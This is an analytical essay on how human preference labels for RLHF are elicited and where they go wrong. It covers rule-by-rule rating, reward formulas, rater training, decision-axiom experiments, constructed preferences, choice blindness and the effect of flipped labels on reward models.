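A rater's overall choice doesn't show which rule decided it. According to the survey of RLHF, researchers in 2022 proposed giving raters several written rules and asking about each one separately, to improve the quality of the labels. DeepMind used this approach for its chatbot Sparrow. Other researchers replaced the raters with a language model that generated feedback from a list of rules.

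If raters label each rule separately, the developer can change the priorities later without collecting new labels. When a response follows a rule about medical advice but breaks one about politeness, for example, the developer can decide afterwards how much politeness matters. A single overall label would have combined the two judgments permanently. The drawback is that a formula replaces the rater's overall judgment, and the dress-code and school-meal experiments showed that a formula's results can differ from the verdicts of people who judge the whole case.

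*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates helpfulness from safety for models that answer questions about images. Its published criteria for helpfulness exclude any consideration of harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question can get a high score, while a bare refusal gets 0. The published text is a prompt for an AI judge, so it shows how the researchers defined helpfulness and safety but not how people would apply the definitions.

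A simple case shows which responses change places. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 3 and harmlessness from −3 to 3. The scores below are plausible readings of the criteria for three replies to a dangerous request:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and harmful | 3 | −2 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safer alternative | 1 | 2 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer adds the scores and gives harmlessness a weight of $\lambda$. The harmful reply comes first if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and the explained refusal comes first if it is above 0.5. The harmful reply ranks above the bare refusal until $\lambda$ reaches 1.5. The bare refusal never comes first, because the explained refusal scores higher on both qualities. Ji and colleagues' training method adjusts the weight as the model learns, to make the model more helpful while keeping harm within a limit.

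The instruction to ignore harm makes each label easier to interpret, but a developer who trained a model on the helpfulness labels without the safety labels would reward detailed help with dangerous requests. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the length of a response, but it contains repeated requests for depth and detail, which usually take more words.

### Scoring first and choosing afterwards

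Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a more elaborate procedure, used for the AI search feature of the Chinese platform RedNote. Expert raters see the user's query, the candidate answers, the notes the search engine retrieved, and an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model they are judging. They first score each answer on minimum requirements such as factual support, safety and format, and then rank the answers in pairs.

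Raters who see the model's own analysis may trust it even when the model has misread the query, and so approve an answer to the wrong question. Wu and colleagues used two groups of raters because model-generated reasoning can influence judgments. A blind group saw only the query and the answer, while an assisted group also saw the automated scoring system's reasoning and the evidence it cited. When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided the case and clarified the standard.

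This is close to a controlled test of a display. If Wu and colleagues assigned raters at random, comparing the groups' scores on the same answers would show how much the reasoning changed people's judgments, and the experts' decisions would suggest which group was right more often. But they used the disagreements to improve the standard, and don't report how often the groups agreed.

The researchers then calibrated automated judges against the experts' labels and combined the judges' scores into one reward. If $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the bottom-line scores and $U$ is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as brevity and variety, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

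$$R = U \cdot \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}.$$

The small constant $\delta$, set to 0.01, keeps the reward from falling to zero when an answer fails one criterion completely.

The paper calls its nine bottom-line criteria non-negotiable, but an answer that gets 0 on one and 1 on the other eight keeps 60% of its reward. If that answer is otherwise perfect, with $U = 1$, it scores 0.60 and beats an answer that passes every criterion but has $U = 0.55$. An expert who thought one such failure made an answer unusable would prefer the second answer. An answer that fails two criteria keeps 36%, and an invented fact might well cause two failures, because one criterion covers the first sentence and another covers every claim. With a single bottom-line score, the same failure would leave only 1% of the reward, so adding criteria reduces the penalty for failing any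 one of them.

A model trained with the formula scored 0.984 on the researchers' automated measure of factual reliability, compared with 0.971 for a model trained with a plain weighted sum. The automated judges ranked pairs of answers the same way as the experts about 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 72% for two other kinds of automated judge. That comparison favours the researchers' system, because they had continually calibrated it to the same expert standard.

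Wu and colleagues also gave the new model to a random share of RedNote's users, who had never read the guidelines. The share of searches in which users stayed on the answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and immediate repeat searches fell by 2.81%. This is a better check than agreement with the people who wrote the guidelines, although five seconds of attention is weak evidence that an answer was right. The test compared the new model with the one it replaced, so it can't show how much the rating procedure contributed.

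### Auditing what raters decided

Even a detailed guideline leaves cases for raters to settle. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many such cases there are. They took 21 general principles, such as avoiding racism, being helpful and protecting free speech, and asked GPT-4o which of two responses each principle favoured. The responses came from two public data sets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's safety data set, PKU-SafeRLHF.

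They sorted the pairs into three groups. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either response. Conflicts made up 15 to 20% of the pairs. Raters gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty and low priority to being helpful, but no principle won every time. The low priority of helpfulness is unsurprising, because Anthropic had asked the raters about harm.

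Buyl and colleagues were more concerned about the consensus pairs, where the principles settled which response was better. They call a human choice against the consensus arbitrary. Raters made such choices in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in HH-RLHF. In the Peking data they did so in 14.4% when giving a general preference, 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.0% when judging safety.

The word "arbitrary" is too strong. The raters never received these 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them. A consensus can also rest on a single principle while the other 20 are neutral, and a rater who cared about something outside the list would then count as arbitrary. GPT-4o's judgments contain errors, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it may favour its perspective. When they tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, mainly because it was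 agreeing with itself.

Ordinary mistakes may explain much of the result for HH-RLHF. If Anthropic's raters and researchers shared a standard and were equally accurate, their 63% agreement would mean that each chose the worse response about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because the 63% figure and the audit come from different samples.

Buyl and colleagues also trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, and these went against the consensus about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the human choices. The rate probably dropped because a reward model averages over many raters, so random slips tend to cancel out. The remaining 22% could reflect preferences that the principles leave out, mistakes that many raters share, or errors by the reward models and GPT-4o. A developer would want to correct the shared mistakes but keep the preferences, and the audit can't separate them.

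Buyl and colleagues also asked language models which response they preferred before and after training with these reward models. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3 8B went against the consensus 66% of the time before training and 67% after. Mistral-7B did so 8% of the time before and 9% after. They suggest that the raters' priorities may not carry over from the reward model to the trained system. But choosing at random would go against the consensus only half the time, so Llama's 66% may have more to do with how it handled the question than with its priorities. Training also changes what a model writes, but may not change how it compares two given responses. Applying the 21 principles to the models' own responses before and after training would be a better test.

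The method would be more useful with the guideline that raters received. A developer could then count the conflicts the guideline leaves unresolved and look for rules that raters often break. Outsiders can rarely do this. Anthropic published only excerpts from its longer instructions, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. It adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data.

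D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, treating RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether a system serves people with different values, and that the rules built into these systems are hard to scrutinise.

Readers of an opinion poll expect to learn the exact question, how the pollster found the respondents and how many people answered. This suggests that developers should publish the equivalents for preference data, which are the full guideline with its revisions, the screening test and how many candidates failed it, and the rules for discarding answers. They could also publish answers to some of the same pairs from raters who saw only a one-line question, so that readers could judge how much the guideline changed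 the answers.

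## Older studies of rater training and of teaching people decision rules

Researchers in two older fields tried to make people's judgments fit a model, then checked whether the judgments improved. Psychologists trained people to avoid certain suspicious patterns in their ratings of workers. Decision researchers explained the rules of rational choice to people who had broken them.

### Training raters to avoid suspicious patterns

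People who appraise workers often give one person similar ratings on every trait, which psychologists call halo, or give nearly everyone high ratings, which they call leniency. Rater error training taught people to recognise and avoid both. Trainers assumed that good ratings have a moderate average and vary from trait to trait, so they taught towards a target pattern, much as a lesson on partial return teaches towards a target preference model.

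Bernardin and Pence tested this training in 1980. Their trained raters acquired a new habit of giving lower marks that varied more between traits, but the marks were no more accurate. A small example shows how such training can even make marks worse. Suppose a worker deserves 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 on three traits:

| | Planning | Communication | Care | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved marks | 6 | 6 | 5 | |
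| Marks before training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Marks after training | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

The second set of marks shows less halo and less leniency, but its error is five times as large. The rater's first three marks were similar because the worker really was good at all three things.

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s and found that researchers defined and calculated rating errors inconsistently. Bernardin and Buckley (1981) argued that trainees could easily tell which pattern of ratings the experimenters wanted, which is another reason to distrust the training results.

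### Scoring raters against experts

To find out whether training helped, researchers needed to know what ratings the workers deserved. For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), researchers videotaped people performing two jobs, and 14 experts carefully rated each performer on several dimensions. The average of the experts' ratings served as the true score. The experts agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

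A rater can differ from the true scores in several ways. Let $e_{ij}$ be the rater's mark for worker $i$ on trait $j$ minus the true score. With $n$ workers and $k$ traits, the mean squared error has four parts:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\bar e_i - \bar e)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (\bar e_j - \bar e)^2 + \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} (e_{ij} - \bar e_i - \bar e_j + \bar e)^2.$$

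Here $\bar e$ is the average error, $\bar e_i$ is the average for one worker and $\bar e_j$ is the average for one trait. The first part comes from marking everyone too high or too low, the second from overrating some workers relative to others, and the third from overrating some traits relative to others. The last part covers errors about a worker's particular strengths and weaknesses, such as failing to notice that one worker communicates unusually well. The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished these parts in 1955, and the 1977 study used the last one, which he called differential accuracy.

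Which part matters depends on what the marks are for. If a manager adds up each worker's marks only to see who did better, only the second part can change the answer. Comparisons of whole trajectory segments work the same way, because an error that affects both segments equally cancels out. Training could therefore make raters much better at describing each worker's strengths without improving any overall comparison.

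The expert standard has limits too. If 0.97 is the reliability of the average of all 14 experts, a single expert's reliability would be only about 0.70. Adding experts would make the average more stable, but it wouldn't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for confident speakers. The tapes in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) allow a partial check for shared bias, because the actors followed scripts that depicted realistic levels of effectiveness. The scriptwriters therefore had an intended level in mind before any expert rated the performance.

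### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed what became known as frame-of-reference training. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), they were responding to the inconsistent results of error training. Trainees learn what good and poor performance look like on each dimension, and they usually practise on examples and get feedback. A trainer might show a tape, explain why the worker earns a 3 for communication rather than a 5, and then have the trainees mark another tape. The training doesn't cover how marks should be distributed.

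*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared error training with accuracy training in an experiment that measured both the supposed errors and the accuracy of the ratings. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed the research, sorting the training into four kinds and looking separately at halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is an effective way to improve accuracy.

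It is less clear which part of the training improves accuracy. *Rater training*, a later paper on the effects of content, practice and feedback, argues that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. In its own experiment, which had a stricter control group, repeated practice at rating improved accuracy. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* added a control group that received numerical feedback on its accuracy but no lecture. A similar group in the delivery experiments would have helped separate the effect of the lesson on regret from the effect of the extra practice that came with it.

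The benefit may also depend on the job. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees who were suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. Perhaps surgeons already share a standard for a well-tied knot. But the trial was small, and with about 24 people per group, a comparison of average scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

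The larger problem is that the experts who train raters often also set the marks used to test them. If they teach trainees to give confident speech a high mark and then compare the trainees' marks with their own, measured accuracy will rise whether or not confidence matters in the job. The reviews therefore show that people can learn a standard from examples, but not that the standard is right. This should still encourage companies that train raters of language-model responses with answers the companies have graded themselves. To test the standard itself, researchers would need a measure that the experts didn't produce, such as the worker's later sales.

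### An axiom and a reason to break it

Decision researchers used expected utility theory as their standard, because there are no true scores for how much a person should like a lottery. In this theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest average utility. The theory's axioms are the conditions that a person's choices must meet to fit this description.

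One of them is independence. If someone prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery $r$, in the same proportion, shouldn't reverse the preference:

$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda p + (1-\lambda)r \succ \lambda q + (1-\lambda)r.$$

For example, suppose you prefer a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15. Someone then puts one red ball and three white balls in a bag and draws one. If it is white, you get nothing. If it is red, you get whichever of the two options you picked beforehand. The choice is now between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $15. The white balls affect both options equally, so independence requires you to pick the $10 again.

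Someone who takes the certain $10 but then switches to the 20% chance of $15 can't be maximising expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that $10 has more than 0.8 times the utility of $15, and the second means that it has less. But the person might defend both choices on the grounds that gambling away a certain $10 would feel terrible, whereas the second lottery will probably pay nothing whichever option they pick.

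Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, once made choices that broke his own axioms. On reflection he changed his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same, using the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. They gave people written arguments for and against their choices and let them choose again. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few people changed their choices. The study had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments that met modern standards confirmed the finding.

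The people who kept their choices may have rejected the principle, misunderstood the argument or not cared enough to reconsider. Those who revised them may have been deferring to an expert. The researchers hadn't first asked people whether they wanted to follow the principle in general.

### Letting people revise the choice or the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, six axioms drawn as coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, participants could have it applied to a future choice or make that choice themselves, and their pay could depend on the result. On average, about 85% chose to have an axiom applied. They then made 33 lottery choices, many of which the researchers had picked to provoke violations. People who had chosen an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not chosen it, a difference that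 could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Someone might have endorsed independence and then switched to the 20% chance of $15. If this person could have revised only the lottery choices and had left them unchanged, the researchers could not have told whether they rejected the rule or ignored the question. The option to drop the rule let participants indicate that the rule was the mistake.

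Participants might still have changed their choices out of obedience. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed axioms, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% of participants endorsed each reversed axiom. The researchers also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using the independence axiom and its reverse.

| Rule that conflicted with the choices | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left both |
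|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Six reversed axioms, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results suggest that people treated many violations as mistakes in their choices, though this differed widely between axioms. People changed their choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C), but in only 34% of conflicts with independence. These are percentages of conflicts, not of people.

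In the online experiment, people changed their choices to fit reversed independence just as often as to fit the real axiom. The comparison is imperfect because only a quarter of participants endorsed the reversed rule, and those who did tended to understand the task less. Even so, changing a choice to fit independence is poor evidence that someone accepts the axiom. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. One participant said the choices that broke the rule were the hardest to make. That person may have had no firm preference to correct and may have used the rule to form one.

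Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of them. One is transitivity, and the other is that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They found no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

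### A dispute about who made a mistake

Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd reversed rules because they suspected that these had made the real rules look better. They also tested pairs of lotteries in which people might have a reason to violate an axiom. In one pair, both lotteries had a 20% chance of €30, but the first had a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first has better odds, so by the axiom of dominance everyone should choose it. But the same random number decided both lotteries, and whenever the second paid €30, the first paid nothing. Someone who would strongly regret missing the €30 therefore has a reason to choose the second.

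Average endorsement in the main sample of 237 people was 61%, well below Nielsen and Rehbeck's 85%. Each person could then review all the choices related to an axiom at once, including the ones that already followed it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing and following the axiom, and as intentional if they ended up doing neither. Of the cases they could classify this way, 70% were intentional.

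That figure probably exaggerates how many people deliberately rejected an axiom. Someone who declined the rule at the start, broke it by accident and then skipped the revision counts as having broken it intentionally. The published rates imply that in about 143 cases a person declined an axiom and then broke it, and that the researchers classified about 167 cases as intentional. If nobody in those 143 cases changed anything, they would make up most of the intentional violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck's classification has the opposite weakness. They offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the rule, so it leaves out people who rejected it from the start.

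Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found that people kept violating dominance after training, although it is one of the easiest axioms to defend.

### Testing raters of agent behaviour the same way

Appraisal researchers had to measure accuracy separately from halo and leniency, and decision researchers had to measure endorsement separately from obedience to the axioms. A designer who trains raters likewise needs to measure accuracy and endorsement as well as conformance. In the delivery task, the true rewards provide a firmer standard of accuracy than expert opinion. For a real robot, a designer could copy the videotape method by having several experts study a small set of segments at length, perhaps with recordings of what happened next. The designer would then average their judgments,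 though this would not remove any bias the experts share.

It would take little effort to test whether raters endorse a rule they have been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the rule they had learned, but didn't let them drop it. A designer could first ask raters whether they want a rule such as "choose the path with the higher score so far" to decide for them, then show them pairs where the rule contradicts their own choice and let them change either the choice or the rule. Some pairs should show no conflict, and some raters should see a reversed rule. If most raters keep their choices and drop the rule, the designer has a reason to change the learner's model instead of the way people give preferences.

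The test fits regret better than partial return, because regret is supposed to describe good judgment and raters' refusal to endorse it would count against it. Partial return can be a convenient target even if raters think it is a poor way to judge driving. The designer needs to know the true rewards to find pairs that conflict with either rule, whereas a decision researcher can spot a violation of transitivity without knowing what anyone values.

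The logistic rule predicts some violations of transitivity. If three segments have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a rater who follows the rule exactly will give circular preferences about 13% of the time. Letting raters correct these answers would make them more consistent, but it would also remove errors that a partial-return learner needs. A designer who runs such a test should therefore keep the first answers for the learner and use the revisions to decide which preference model the learner should assume.

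## Evidence on whether elicitation changes the preference or only its expression

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their displays, lessons and questions change how people turn a reward function into choices, but not the reward function itself. Their experiments couldn't test this, because the researchers taught participants the rewards and never measured what participants themselves cared about, before or afterwards.

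Teaching the rewards also gave participants a fixed list of values to refer to. People who judge a household robot or a chatbot's reply have no such list, and their values may be vaguer and easier to change.

### One set of answers, two explanations

Choices alone often can't show whether a lesson changed the rater's rule or values. In the earlier example, segment A collects two coins but ends one square further from the goal, while segment B drives straight towards it. A rater who judges by regret and values a coin at 1 chooses B 88% of the time. Suppose that after a lesson on partial return, the same rater chooses A 88% of the time.

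The rater may have switched to partial return, as the designer intended, or may still judge by regret but now value a coin at 3. Either change would produce the same answers. If coins disappear once the van collects them and no others are nearby, the best possible total is $-3 + 6 + 44 = 47$ after A and $-3 + 48 = 45$ after B. The regret model then also gives A a probability of 88%.

Pairs of routes that share a starting square and a final square can separate the two explanations. The value of the final square is the same for both routes, so in a task without chance, partial return and regret predict the same choice. Suppose both routes take three moves and one collects an extra coin. Under either rule, raters choose the route with the extra coin 73% of the time if they value a coin at 1 and 95% of the time if they value it at 3. A designer could include such pairs before and after a lesson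 to check whether raters' value for a coin has changed.

This check doesn't work for comparisons of single chatbot responses, because all three preference models predict the same choices there. An instruction that changes raters' choices must therefore change how much they care about each criterion, how they read the question or how many mistakes they make.

### Preferences that form during the question

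Elicitation can leave a preference unchanged only if the preference existed before the question. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt that it always does. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of Paul Slovic's 1995 paper, people don't have a complete ranking of options in their heads, and instead build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. One piece of evidence is that people may choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher rating. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

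In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), Payne, Bettman and Schkade compared measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposed a "building code" for the people who ask the questions. If they are right, even a plain question like "Which do you prefer?" influences the answer, because it draws attention to some considerations and away from others.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a celebrity is a good role model, and a rater compares a neutral reply with a frank one. The neutral reply leads by 2 when the rater thinks about fairness and trails by 2 when the rater thinks about evasiveness. If each consideration comes to mind half the time, the rater chooses the neutral reply 50% of the time. If instructions that mention balance make the rater think about fairness 90% of the time, the rater chooses the neutral reply 80% of the time, and the learner infers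 that it leads by about 1.4.

The instructions changed the rater's overall verdict but not their view of fairness and evasiveness. Whether they changed the rater's preference depends on whether "preference" means the verdict or that view. A learner that estimates one score per response records only the verdict.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more concerned about questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. The delivery task is very different from those questions, so its results are a poor guide to how much elicitation shapes judgments about them.

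### Defending a choice that someone else made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After ten of the comparisons, Wu asked them to justify their choice on a new page. The page showed the response they had chosen in six cases and, without telling them, the one they had rejected in the other four. The response wasn't labeled A or B, and people could no longer see the other one.

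People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of swaps. Language models sorted the explanations that Wu's participants wrote, with some manual checking:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't their choice | 9.0% |
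| Described the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the screen | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either response | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

"Undetected" is slightly misleading for these results, because it means only that the person didn't object. Eleven people objected at least once, and another nine never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have taken the swap for a fault in the website and written something to get to the next page. In a third of cases the explanation fitted the original choice, so those people still had some memory of it.

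People with stable values can also fail to notice a swap. Someone who always cares more about accuracy than friendliness can forget which of two short, mediocre answers they picked a moment ago. These pairs were also hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the labels in the original data only 56.1% of the time. To find out whether participants' preferences were stable, Wu would have had to show them both responses again and ask for a second choice, which the paper lists as future work.

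The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data, because companies record the first click, which the swap didn't affect. But the experiment does give designers a reason to distrust written explanations as proof of what a rater values, because in 42 cases people gave specific reasons for preferring a response they had rejected. It is also a reason for caution about showing raters their earlier answers and asking them to stay consistent. Wu cites studies in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and swapping their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In those cases, a false record of a preference seems to have created a real one. Wu didn't test whether this happens to raters of chatbot responses.

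### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. The margin is the average gap between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for a model with 2 billion parameters. Accuracy hardly changed, with the smaller model losing 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped and 4.5 points when 30% were swapped.

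Wu sees this as a hidden danger, because a company that monitors only accuracy wouldn't notice the damage. But the logistic rule predicts much the same pattern. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, a response that raters choose with probability $p$ appears as the winner with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

As long as the fraction of wrong labels, $\varepsilon$, is below one half, the better response is still chosen more often, so with enough data the learner gets the order right. For close pairs, the inferred reward gap is multiplied by about $1 - 2\varepsilon$. It therefore halves when a quarter of the labels are wrong, an error rate within the range Wu found. Halving every reward doesn't change the decisions of an agent trained on them.

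Real training sets are limited, so random flips also do some lasting damage. With 10% of labels wrong, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, although some reversals would happen between any two models trained separately. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Their picks got worse as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50%, where the labels contain no information, the picks were no better than random. Even at 50%, the reward models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of candidates.

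In another test, Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clear ones left most of it. This is surprising because the label on a close pair is already nearly random, and reversing the clear pairs should teach the model the opposite of what raters wanted. Wu's argument that choice blindness is especially harmful relies on this result, so the result needs to be explained and replicated.

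The larger problem is that random flips imitate constructed preferences poorly, as Wu acknowledges, because layout and wording push many raters the same way. If a question leads most raters to favour polite answers, their held-out judgments will favour polite answers too, because the same question produced them. Accuracy on those judgments would stay high even if the raters' ordinary preferences were quite different.

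### When the same person answers twice

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting responses by what produced them.

| Kind of response | How it arises | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
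| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task, or the interface is at fault | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real value or taste | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

A designer can test whether a stated preference is genuine by repeating the question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking about different cases that involve the same value. A genuine preference should mostly stay the same across all four tests. However, the tests don't detect a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way.

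The researchers looked for repeated questions in PRISM, a public data set in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a person's scores for an identical response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

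These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on their view of the content, since the scores themselves look alike. They treat an unstable score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they think nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They treat an unstable score for a controversial answer as a constructed preference because the answer raises real considerations. People may also use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next without changing which of two responses they would choose.

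The evidence on rewording comes from PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. In three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. That person may have had a stable view about sabotage but not recognised the second prompt as a request for it.

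PluriHarms is also the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so the errors don't simply cancel out. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but the main text gives it as the gap between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves would move the average by about 6.6 points.)

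The remaining raters' verdicts aren't necessarily more genuine. Someone who gives every alarming prompt a 100 is perfectly consistent and has no room to vary upwards, so a consistency filter may favour strict raters whether or not they think carefully. Removing raters from a small group can also easily change its verdict. If five raters split three to two, removing two at random reverses the majority 30% of the time. The 18.6% should therefore be compared with the share of verdicts that would reverse if the same number of raters were removed at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

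Their critics can reply that inconsistent answers still contain information. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the logistic rule already represents as a gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, and agree that training on such answers can be reasonable. But they object that an average of 75% can hide different situations. One rater might choose A 75% of the time under each of two wordings, while another always chooses A under the first wording and half the time under the second. A designer who uses only the first wording would see 75% from the first rater and 100% from the second.

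Consistency tests can't show whether a lesson or guideline has changed somebody's values, though. A rater who has learned to add up the score so far should give steady answers when a designer repeats the question or swaps the two clips. In the delivery experiments, the answers of people who had learned this rule could pass most consistency tests for genuine preferences, even though many of them doubted the rule. A designer would have to compare their answers with those they gave before the lesson, or with those they give long after it.

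### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied how people behaved after the reason for changing their behaviour had gone. They report five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an announcement from the researchers' university, WashU.

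*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the set-up in detail. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. In a second experiment, which recruited 339 people, participants also rejected unfair offers more often when only others would meet the AI, and their rejection rate didn't differ significantly from that of participants who expected to meet it themselves.

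Acting on these principles cost participants very little. Their bonus was 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. They also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

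This change in behavior may not reflect a change in preference. Accepting $2 is a decision about one's own money, while rejecting it in front of a learning AI also signals how the AI should treat people. Suppose people accept a $2 offer half the time in private and 30% of the time when they are training an AI. A learner that treats both as private choices infers that accepting and rejecting are equally good in the first case, and that rejecting is better by 0.85 in log-odds in the second. The first estimate suits an AI that has to predict what people will accept, and the second may suit one that has to learn what people want it to offer. The robot that can't tell whether its user is teaching it has the same problem.

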